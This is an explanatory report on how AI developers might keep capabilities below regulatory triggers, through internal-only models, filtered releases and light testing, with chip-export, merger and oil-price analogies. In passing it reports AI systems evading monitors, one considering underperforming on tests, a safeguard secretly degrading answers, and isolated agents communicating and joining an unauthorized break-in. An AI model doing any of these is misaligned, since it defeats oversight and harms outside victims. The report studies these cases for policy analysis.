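A short delay can still hide a lot if progress is fast. Suppose the score of Northgate's strongest model on the test of 100 software flaws rises 5 points a month. If the company releases each version six weeks after finishing it, the public version is about 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 points behind. With a nine-month delay, it is 45 points behind. If the model then helps Northgate's engineers so much that progress rises to 8 points a month, the same six-week delay hides 12 points.

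One reader of Kokotajlo's essay doubted that such a lead would stay secret in any useful sense. The reader argued that progress is almost predictable and everyone knows which problems come next, so outsiders can guess what a company several months ahead has solved. This is plausible for the general level of capability, but officials may want more than a guess as a reason to intervene. In June they acted only after someone had shown them a particular jailbreak.

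### How far the law reaches unreleased models

Kwon and Casper compared four laws and bills as they stood in January 2026 and found that none gives regulators a reliable view of models used only inside a company. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act come closest. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company must publish a report on a model only when it releases the model. But they also require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to send regulators confidential summaries every quarter.

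These duties have gaps. A large developer must review its risk assessment before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the term. Regulators receive summaries without the underlying test results and cannot check the summaries independently. New York makes large developers register every two years, so officials know who the developers are but not which models they have. California has no register, but its law protects employees who report safety concerns, which New York's does not.

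The quarterly schedule is another weakness, because an internal model can change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further and connects to new tools throughout February. Each change looks too small to report, and the company decides which changes count. By March the model may be able to do things the January assessment didn't cover.

It is less clear whether European law covers models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act appears to exclude them, because it covers general-purpose models once a company places them on the market. Kwon and Casper think the Act can still apply. It treats a model as on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which can include the company's own use. A company arguably does this when its engineers connect a model to its code and servers.

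Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt, but Kwon and Casper argue that the exemption doesn't cover speeding up work on commercial products. Their reading is untested, and even if it is right, regulators would mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures for an internal model, because detailed reports on test results aren't due until the company places a model on the market.

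The fourth text is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. However, its ban on deployment without compliance would apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody. Officials would also have to know which company to ask, and they would have no sign that a purely internal model exists. Before they could demand the information, they would have to establish that the law applies, which requires the same information.

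A developer can therefore stay largely out of officials' sight by not releasing a model, at least until something goes wrong. This is harder to do legally in California and New York than elsewhere, because a company that used a powerful model heavily and left it out of its quarterly summaries would probably be breaking the law. But officials might learn of the violation only from an employee.

### Releasing a model with some abilities blocked

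A developer can sell a strong model but block access to its alarming capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes this approach for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products that share one set of trained parameters. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. If it finds signs of hacking, it passes the conversation to a second AI model, which helps determine whether to block it. When a conversation is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app notifies the user. Programmers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

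Similar filters cover biology, chemistry, and attempts to train another model on Fable 5's answers. On cybersecurity, Anthropic did more than its own rules required. It placed the model in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, but added the filter because it thought the test results were strong enough to justify it.

The difference between the two products is large. Anthropic tested its models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Each flaw has 16 markers of progress, from triggering a crash to running an attacker's own code. Mythos 5 reached 78% of the markers and Opus 4.8 reached 40%. Anthropic reports no separate cyber scores for Fable 5 because, it says, the filter sends such work to Opus 4.8, so the two perform almost identically. An outsider who tested only the public Fable 5 would therefore see a score of about 40%,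 although Mythos 5 reached 78% with the same parameters.

The filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts at this test, but only after an average of 27 turns, or steps in the model's work, so the stronger model had presumably made some progress by then. A developer that blocks abilities depends on the filter working at all times and against everyone who tries to get past it, because one unforeseen way of asking can be enough to bring on a government order, as the June jailbreak showed.

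The filter also does not prevent theft of the model. Anthropic judged that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the parameters. It did not think such states were making this a priority. Still, a filter on the public product should do little to reassure a government that worries mainly about foreign espionage.

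The filters also block some harmless work by ordinary customers, because Anthropic admits that it favored broad coverage over precision to launch sooner. They also interfere with independent testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Professional testers had trouble telling which model they were measuring.

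Suppose a tester gives a filtered model 100 programming tasks. The filter sends 60 of them to an older model, which solves 40% of such tasks, and the other 40 to the new model, which solves 80%. Together they solve 24 + 32 = 56 tasks. That score doesn't measure either model's ability, and it would change if the company adjusted the filter.

At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards gave users less effective answers, without telling them, when they asked for help building a frontier language model. Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. The system card mentioned the practice, which caused what the programmer Willison called a "huge outcry". Anthropic soon made the safeguard visible, with a spokesperson telling Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." Opus 4.8 now takes over these requests too.

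For those few days, an affected user could have concluded that Fable 5 was poor at this kind of work. The episode shows that a company can make a model look weaker than it is on a chosen subject. Anthropic did not hide the limit from the government, since any official could have read the system card. Customers in this case objected more to the secrecy than to the limit. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the refusals, but he still welcomed the change.

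The public version of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model OpenAI later shelved, refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI announced that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Mint explains this as the ability, given the right tools and access, to discover new vulnerabilities and work out an attack on a secure system without step-by-step human help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also found in simulations that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks. Anyone who followed these announcements knew far more about Astra than a customer could learn by using it.

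### Testing less or reporting less

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and change the evidence others see, most simply by choosing which version to report on. Anthropic published Mythos 5's cyber results with safeguards switched off, reasoning that the underlying model matters most for judging risk. If it had reported only on the filtered product, the published score would have been close to Opus 4.8's 40% instead of 78%, and still accurate.

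Officials can use test results from before safeguards are added to judge what a thief, an employee or a successful jailbreaker could get from a model. Results from after safeguards are added show what an ordinary customer can get, and they depend on the filter as much as on the model. A report that gives one figure without saying which version was tested is of little use. If a rule required results only for the version on sale, a company could comply by improving its filter.

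Testing less has a similar effect. Northgate's testers stopped at 60 flaws, when better tools and some extra training would have got the model to 80. This kind of error always understates what the model can do, because testers report the highest score they find, and trying another method can raise that score but can't lower it. Lucky runs and faulty grading can inflate a score, but careful testers can catch these by repeating the test.

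In Anthropic's own tests, almost no extra effort from the testers was needed to raise a model's score slightly. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 sometimes stopped before it had used all its allotted turns. When the test software told it to keep trying, its average rose from 10.44 to 10.75 of the 16 markers, a gain of only about 3%.

Extra effort made more difference in tests of whether a model can act without a monitor noticing. At first, Mythos 5 scored below the older Mythos Preview. After Anthropic improved the instructions automatically or trained the model on its own successful attempts, Mythos 5 came close to the older model's ordinary score. Someone who saw only the first results would have thought the newer model was clearly less capable of evading monitors.

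Some abilities appear only when skilled people work with the model for a long time. In one exercise, Anthropic had six teams of biologists design a defense against an imaginary crop disease with help from Mythos 5. Three teams included specialists in plant disease, but two of the three teams without specialists did better than every team that had them. Six teams provide only weak evidence, but a quiz on plant biology would not have revealed this effect.

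Even testers who try hard may fail to find the limit of a model's capability. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR concluded that it could not use these tasks to set an upper bound on the model's capability, and that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

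A developer can underestimate a model's ability without meaning to. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic admits that mistakes it found late in testing had put it at risk of underestimating the model. Anthropic also noticed that a version of Mythos 5 trained not to refuse requests still sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on harmful biology tasks, though the company didn't think this had changed its conclusions.

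None of these documents suggests that a developer tested lightly to stay below a trigger. Testing lightly would be a poor strategy for most companies, because they need to know what their models can do. Anthropic built its filters for Fable 5 because its tests had shown what the model could do without them. A developer that tested lightly would save money on testing and avoid an awkward report, but its staff would be using a model whose dangers they had chosen not to measure. The developer and the government might then both learn of an ability only when someone used it in an attack.

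### Who judges a model that few people know about

Kokotajlo opposes secrecy mostly because of who would make the decisions. He expects the first company to build AGI to keep it secret for some months, partly because its leaders fear a public backlash, faster competition, and perhaps being shut down. During that time, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

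He thinks such a group would probably get it wrong. Some failures would lead an AI system to stop people from noticing and correcting them, and in a very capable system one such failure could be catastrophic. Outside experts might catch it, but the company and the White House would hesitate to bring many in, because any of them might leak information. Even if the system were safe, the same few people would control its unprecedented power and might be tempted to use it to protect themselves.

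Kokotajlo expects the company's leaders to tell the president about a secret AI project but hide it from Congress and the public. They would tell the president because an employee who then went public would look like a traitor rather than a whistleblower. His precedent is the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He expects China to learn about a secret AI project too, so secrecy would mainly keep Americans uninformed.

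His remedy is for the company to publish what its strongest internal models can do, along with its argument that they are safe, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. The parameters would stay secret. One commenter objected that this would help competitors catch up by revealing which lines of research work. Another replied that people in the industry and their investors largely know already, while everyone else can dismiss the rumors as hype until a credible source confirms them.

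The argument applies most strongly to a developer that keeps a model internal and says nothing about it, or that tests a model lightly and reports the result as reassuring. It applies less to Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview, because outsiders could at least read about the tests and dispute the conclusions. But most outsiders could not run their own tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that its judgments of capability relied increasingly on opinion and less on clear measurements.

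One commenter questioned whether telling the government would spread power at all. If the developers informed the president honestly, the commenter argued, control would pass to him, either through open nationalization or through quieter pressure. If they went public and tried to set up a democratic process, the government would notice and take that over too. The commenter thought no existing method could fairly combine the preferences of all humanity, so some small group would end up in charge in any case.

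The reply is a good objection to telling only the White House, the arrangement Kokotajlo fears. It is a weaker objection to telling the public, because it assumes that Congress, the courts and voters could do nothing with the information. It also doesn't show that secrecy is safer, since a developer that tells nobody has already put a small group in charge.

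## Does staying just below a regulatory line work?

AI thresholds are too new for anyone to have measured whether a developer gains by staying just below one. Companies in other industries have tried this for longer, and the best-documented recent case involves the chips used to train AI models.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which later issued the directive against Anthropic, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license only for chips that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores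 300 × 16 = 4,800.

The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so a manufacturer could escape it by slowing the connections and leaving the processor alone. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, did this with the A800 and H800, which it designed for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware puts their connection speeds at 400 and 450 gigabytes per second. Slower connections can slow a large training run, which spreads one calculation over thousands of chips. But the same article reports that by late 2023 Chinese companies were training AI on the H800 without significant problems.

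The Bureau of Industry and Security reached a similar conclusion in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), writing that some uncontrolled chips could be nearly as good for training as the controlled ones. As CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out, the bureau therefore stopped using connection speed, the measure Nvidia had designed its chips around. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a license. The bureau also added a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data-center chip that scored at least 1,600 needed a license if its density was 5.92 or more.

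The density test deals with buyers who replace one powerful chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a buyer wants three chips that score 1,600 each instead of one that scores 4,800. If each has an area of 250 square millimeters, its density is 1,600 / 250 = 6.4, and all three need a license. To avoid that without reducing performance, the manufacturer would have to make each chip larger than 270 square millimeters, which makes it more expensive.

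Officials said the new test would cover the A800 and H800, according to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily. They also wanted to see what companies built just below the limits, so they required sellers of certain weaker chips, including many data-center chips that scored between 2,400 and 4,800, to notify the government before exporting them to China. Officials then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a license, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*.

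Nvidia responded with three more chips, the H20, L20 and L2, which analysts at SemiAnalysis described as "perfectly straddling the line". The Japanese bank MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) gives the H20 a score of about 2,400, where the notification range begins. The H200, a full-strength chip of the same generation, scores about 15,800.

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit and it still let China do AI, she would "control it the very next day" (Martin 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*). But the government let Nvidia sell the H20 for more than a year.

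During that time the H20 became more useful for frontier AI work, though Nvidia hadn't changed it. The chip is slow at training but good at inference, which means running an already trained model. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted the sales stopped, calculates in *The H20 Problem* that the chip is 20% faster at inference than the banned H100. Officials wrote the limits when inference was a small part of frontier development. Developers have since started using it to generate training data, train models by trial and error and let models reason for longer.

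By early 2025 three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. The Institute for Progress argued that the sales were probably illegal even though the chip was below the limits, because a separate rule prohibits supplying chips for supercomputers in China. The buyers would have needed about 500 data centers, each with fewer than 2,700 chips, to keep every installation below supercomputer size.

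Soon afterwards, in April, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it the exports violated the supercomputer rule. The think tank had recommended an "is informed" letter, the tool Commerce used against Anthropic 14 months later.

The policy then loosened. By December 2025 MUFG listed the H20 as approved for China, and on December 8 the Trump administration announced that it would also allow sales of the H200, which scores more than three times the main limit. McGuire says in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the decision rested partly on a fear that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, which he disputes. Even after these approvals, Nvidia's August 2026 revenue forecast assumed no data-center sales to China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*.

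Staying below the limits gave Nvidia time to sell its chips and earned it a good deal of money. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it, by the Institute for Progress's count, and Chinese companies already had about a million H20s before the large order. But staying below the limits did not give Nvidia lasting protection. Officials stopped sales of the H20 even though its specifications had not changed, and later approved a chip that was far over the limits.

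Nvidia's strategy was a form of restraint, because the chips it sold to China really were weaker and it published their specifications. An AI developer that kept its training compute below a legal threshold would be doing something similar. A developer that only made its model look weaker could expect less patience from the government, since Raimondo objected even to the weaker chips because she considered them still too capable.

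### Mergers just below the notification threshold

Companies in the United States must notify the antitrust agencies before they complete a merger above a certain value. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) examined whether companies arrange deals to avoid this requirement. They found about 40% more deals just below the threshold than the general pattern of deal sizes would predict.

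A company can keep the official price down by paying the seller in other ways. Kepler and colleagues found that deals below the thresholds tended to involve privately held targets and terms such as payments that depend on later results, jobs for the target's managers, and extended insurance for its directors. These terms give the companies more room to assign a low value to the deal.

After such deals, share values, profit margins and product prices rose at both the acquiring companies and their competitors. The competitors' gains are the stronger evidence that the deals weakened competition, because competitors would normally suffer if a merger only made the acquirer more efficient.

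So avoidance appears to have worked well for these companies. Part of the advantage may come from escaping review, whether or not anyone manipulated the price. In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025) studied unreported mergers with publicly traded targets, where the parties have little room to manipulate the deal's size. They still found less competition, less research spending and fewer patents afterwards than with reported mergers.

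A regulated company helps to produce its own test score, just as it helps to set the price of a merger. Northgate, for example, reported a score of 45 for a model that could reach 80.

But a frontier developer would find it much harder to go unnoticed. Any single deal just below the threshold looks ordinary, and Kepler and colleagues could detect the clustering only because they had a large number of deals. Officials can name every company that trains frontier models. The merger results are also a better guide to the published compute thresholds in Europe and California than to the National Security Agency's classified benchmark.

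### Oil prices in 1979

During the 1979 oil crisis, American oil companies faced a situation closer to that of AI developers dealing with the federal government. No one had told them what price would trigger intervention, but they knew that angry voters might demand it.

In *Media, Political Pressure, and the Firm*, Erfle and McMillan (1990) compared the unregulated fuel-oil prices of the major domestic companies with those of less visible competitors. They used the amount of television coverage of the energy crisis as a measure of political pressure. Coverage affected the relative price of home heating oil, but not of residual fuel oil, which is mostly used by power plants, factories and ships.

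The result is more convincing because the same companies sold both products. A general change in their costs or strategy should have affected both prices, but political pressure would mainly affect the price households paid. The evidence is still indirect, since the two fuels had different customers and the researchers could not observe why managers chose a price.

A companion study, *Regulation via Threats* (Erfle, McMillan and Grofman, 1990), supports the political explanation. It found that large, visible companies held back diesel price increases when media coverage of the industry was heavy. They held back less when the government was busy with other matters, or when turmoil in the Middle East gave them another explanation for higher prices. The companies seem to have responded to how likely intervention was at the time.

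None of this shows that restraint prevented intervention. Congress imposed a "windfall profit" tax on crude oil in 1980 anyway. It might have done something harsher if heating oil had cost more, but there is no way to tell.

The oil companies held down the price of heating oil, which voters noticed, and left the price of the other product alone. An AI developer does much the same if it limits its public product while its engineers keep using a stronger model. But the public benefits less from this than households did from cheaper heating oil, because the stronger model could still be stolen or cause an accident inside the company.

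### How regulators respond to avoidance

When companies stay just below a limit, the simplest response is to lower it, but a lower limit also catches harmless products. In 2023 the bureau had to add an exemption for consumer chips, including many gaming chips, because its new tests would otherwise have covered them.

A regulator can also change what it measures, as the bureau did when it dropped connection speed. This makes the company's old design work useless, but the company can then look for whatever the new measure leaves out. The 2023 tests did not cover memory speed, which is a large part of why the H20 could comply and still be very good at inference. The Institute for Progress later proposed limiting memory speed as well.

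A more general answer is to count related activity together, which removes the benefit of splitting something large into small pieces. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models do this with training compute. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), they define it as the cumulative number of operations used to train a model. The AI Act's list of what to count includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

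Suppose Northgate uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP for its main run, 3 × 10^24 for later training by trial and error, and 2 × 10^24 to generate training data with another model. Each figure is below the European threshold of 10^25, but the total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds it. The Commission also treats a model's development as one lifecycle, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes, so Northgate can't restart the count by giving each improved version a new name.

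An annex to the guidelines sets out two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model's architecture, much like the rule of thumb that multiplies parameters by training data. The other starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed actually used and the length of the run. If Northgate runs 5,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40% of it in use, the total is

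5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

A developer that understated the size of its model would thus have to explain what its chips had been doing.

Aggregation is weaker when a second company does some of the training. The Commission generally presumes that a company modifying another company's model has become responsible for a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. Someone could train away the model's refusals with far less compute, which would greatly change what it does for users. The Commission can still judge such a case individually.

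Products can also change after a regulator reviews them. One company told the export-control bureau that a Chinese customer could buy a computer below the supercomputer limit and quietly upgrade it later. The bureau replied that it expected exporters to assess information they received in the normal course of business, and did not expect a statement from every computer user in China. Internal AI models pose the same problem because they can change between quarterly summaries.

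For these reasons, regulators usually keep some discretion. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission has broad freedom to decide whether a model matches "the most advanced models", so a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP can't be sure of avoiding the duties. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, though the EU's AI Office will base its enforcement on them.

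Regulators' discretion makes it risky to stay just below a line, but it also makes the law harder to follow. After the 2022 chip rule, one commenter warned that companies unsure of its meaning would "over-comply" and give up legitimate trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed that its rules were so hard to understand, but it simplified the calculations. Some officials would welcome the same caution from AI developers, though customers would lose useful products that no one had meant to restrict.

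### How hidden capability comes to light

Regulators can close a gap only if they know about it. A developer that conceals a capability is relying on them not to find out, which it doesn't fully control.

Customers and competitors can reveal much about what a company's product can do. The Institute for Progress says that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800 and H20 chips. Those models surprised many American policymakers, who then had to reconsider what the permitted chips could do. Similarly, if a competitor releases a model that can do something Northgate has kept quiet about, officials have reason to ask whether Northgate's model can do it too. A company's silence can also suggest that it is hiding something, as when Soviet scientists noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

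If a filter in a public product hides the ability, any user may find a way past it, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Employees are also a risk, since a model can't be very useful internally unless many of them know about it. One may leak documents, report the company to a regulator or leave for a competitor. Government plans leak too. According to the Institute for Progress, news of planned American controls on advanced memory chips got out nearly six months early, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

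These risks add up over time. Suppose Northgate's secret could get out in five independent ways, each with a 2% chance of happening in any month. The chance that at least one happens within six weeks is 1 − 0.98^7.5, or about 14%. Over nine months it is 1 − 0.98^45, or about 60%. The figures are invented, and real risks are not independent, since an accident may prompt an employee to speak. Still, a company that wants to hide for a few weeks is much more likely to succeed than one that wants to hide for most of a year.

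Accidents are especially hard to plan for, because the people who notice may have no connection to the developer. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face announced it on July 16. OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities, and an unreleased model was reportedly involved.

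The public therefore knew about the break-in four days before OpenAI linked it to its own systems, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret. It might have been able to hide its own part for longer, but it investigated and published its findings.

On August 26 two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports alongside OpenAI's. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The reports described in some detail the behavior of systems that OpenAI had never intended outsiders to see at work.

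OpenAI also faced more political scrutiny in September, when Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. According to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into the AI industry was already under way before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

This attack became public quickly because a victim outside OpenAI noticed it and chose to disclose it. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own servers, outsiders would probably have had to wait for the company or an employee to tell them.

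## Why is restraint costly for a single developer?

A developer that holds back by not building a stronger model has no hidden capability for anyone to expose. But it gives up whatever that model would have earned, and a competitor may build one anyway. Whether restraint makes sense for one company depends on how that loss compares with the risk of intervention.

### A calculation for one company

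Suppose a developer gains G by exceeding a trigger. The government then intervenes with probability p, and if it does, the developer loses C, which includes any part of G that the intervention takes away. A developer that considers only its own profits stays below the trigger when its expected loss, pC, is greater than G.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model above the trigger would earn Northgate an extra $2 billion. An intervention would cost it $5 billion, made up of $3 billion in lost sales and legal costs and $2 billion from customers who switch to competitors and never return. Northgate should stay below the trigger if the probability of intervention is more than 40%, because the expected loss would then exceed the $2 billion gain. The expected loss is $1.5 billion at a probability of 30%, so the company goes ahead, but $2.5 billion at 50%, so it holds back.

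Northgate would have trouble estimating either figure. The federal benchmark is classified, so the company can't easily tell 30% from 50%. As for C, the June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, but the next one might last much longer.

The example also assumes that officials would restrict only Northgate. If they would restrict the whole industry instead, competitors could not take Northgate's customers, and C would fall to $3 billion. With p still at 50%, Northgate's expected loss would be $1.5 billion, less than the $2 billion it would gain, so it would go ahead. If four other developers would also lose $3 billion each, the five would have a combined expected loss of 0.5 × 5 × $3 billion = $7.5 billion. Because this exceeds Northgate's $2 billion gain, the industry as a whole would be better off if Northgate held back, even though Northgate itself would be worse off.

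Restraint looks even worse if a competitor is going to cross the line anyway, because Northgate would lose customers to a better product. If that costs it $1 billion, G rises to $3 billion. When officials restrict only the companies that cross, Northgate's expected loss from crossing is still $2.5 billion, which is less than G and no longer deters it. Staying below the line might again be the better choice if Northgate expected to gain the competitor's customers after an order.

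A single developer gains little by holding back if officials would restrict every developer. Suppose the competitor's model alone creates a 50% chance of intervention and Northgate's would raise it to 60%. By holding back, Northgate gives up $3 billion to avoid an expected loss of 0.1 × $3 billion = $0.3 billion. Northgate's decision therefore depends less on the overall chance of intervention than on how much its own restraint would lower that chance.

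These calculations leave out harm to other people. A developer that worries about causing an accident has a reason to hold back even if it expects no intervention.

### What new models earn

The best public evidence about G comes from Anthropic's prospectus. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company told investors new models drive customers' usage, and therefore its revenue. The company also said that staying at the frontier inherently involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases.

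Anthropic earned more than 80% of one recent quarter's revenue from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If it had released nothing for six months, it would have kept some of that revenue, because many customers would have stayed with the older models. But they could also have left quite easily. Most customers pay by usage, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The five largest provide about a quarter of revenue, and some large customers could reduce or stop their spending.

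The third quarter of 2026 is a rough test of what happens when a developer falls behind. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45%, after growing by 145% in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of its models compared with those of OpenAI and others, though he mentions claims that seasonal effects also contributed. Growth of 145% a quarter would probably have slowed anyway. And 45% in three months is still fast growth, so a company can apparently have the second-best product for a while and still do well.

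A longer pause would cost more because the price of any fixed level of capability keeps falling. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. It also cites figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers, where open-weight models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there. Customers seem willing to pay a lot for the strongest models and very little for the rest. If Northgate stopped improving its model, the model would gradually cease to be one of the strongest, and customers would probably pay much less for it.

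Anthropic also has bills that don't shrink when it slows down. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) counts up to $807 billion in contracts for computing power and other infrastructure, some of which the company must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity. However, it could use chips meant for training to serve customers instead, and it had about $132 billion in cash and accessible investments at the end of June, so it can afford a delay of some weeks.

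A year of restraint would be much harder. According to Dagens PS' *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic's shareholders hoped for was based on forecast revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028. The company's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion.

### What new models add to research

A stronger model can also help its developer build the next one. METR's researchers spent August 12 to October 29 inside Anthropic, reviewing data and interviewing staff. They estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

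The estimate is uncertain. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post by a programmer who uses Claude daily, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, with about 80% of the speed-up probably due to Anthropic's own use of AI. It says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The programmer also found several of the new models worse to work with, and points out that a company can improve quickly on well-specified tasks while its product gets worse at messier ones.

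Even a modest gain in research speed from using a new model adds up over several months. Suppose Northgate and a competitor are level on the test of 100 software flaws. Northgate doesn't build its next model and continues to improve by 5 points a month. The competitor builds one, uses it for research and improves by 8 points a month. After six months Northgate is 18 points behind, in addition to any sales it has lost.

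A developer that builds the stronger model but keeps it off the market avoids this loss, since its engineers can still use the model. Commercial pressure therefore favors gated release or concealment over restraint. Anthropic seems to value this part of G highly. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to competitors if that plan fails.

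### How long a lead lasts

According to ABC News, Amodei believes that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He was arguing that a six-week delay is substantial, so he had a reason to stress how close the race is. Still, if his figures are right, six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one.

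In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic's staff were using the model for most of that time, so the loss was presumably more in sales than in research.

Open-weight models may be closer to closed models than Amodei's range for China suggests. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that they are only about four months behind, according to Yeni Şafak. The estimates may differ because Amodei was thinking of unreleased models, or because Epoch's tests overstate what open-weight models can do. One Chinese company, Moonshot, also offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

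If four months is about right, a developer that stops just below a trigger has roughly that long before anyone can download a comparable model. After that, it has little to sell at a premium, and someone else will probably cross the trigger soon. The delay could be longer if all the leading developers stopped, because other companies can train on the leaders' answers. One developer stopping alone would make little difference to the delay.

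### Anthropic's change to its pause pledge

Anthropic once pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

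Anthropic apparently still has some duty to wait when it is ahead. A reader's comment under *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a fictional post on LessWrong, quotes an appendix that tells Anthropic to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it either uses up its lead or has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. A comment on a fictional post is weak evidence for the wording, but this one is consistent with Semafor's account.

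Competition makes restraint costly for a single developer. A report summarized by Fudan University argues that a laboratory that stops while others continue falls behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. Northgate faced this problem when a competitor was going to cross the threshold for government intervention anyway. Anthropic makes the further argument that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*

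Mowshowitz rejects this general strategy in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic leads others to race by racing itself, and that it could set a good example just as well from second place. If he is right, Anthropic's decisions influence what its competitors do, and the policy is based on a mistaken assumption that Anthropic can only respond to their progress.

The revised rule makes some sense because a developer loses much less by waiting while it is ahead, so it may actually follow the rule. However, the rule offers the least protection when the race is closest, which is when developers may be most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic must also judge the size of its lead without seeing its competitors' unreleased models.

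### The delay of November 2026

Later that year, Anthropic did hold back without waiting for its competitors. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News reported that the company was using the time to move technical staff to safety and security projects and to set up computing systems that better protect its models' parameters from theft. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

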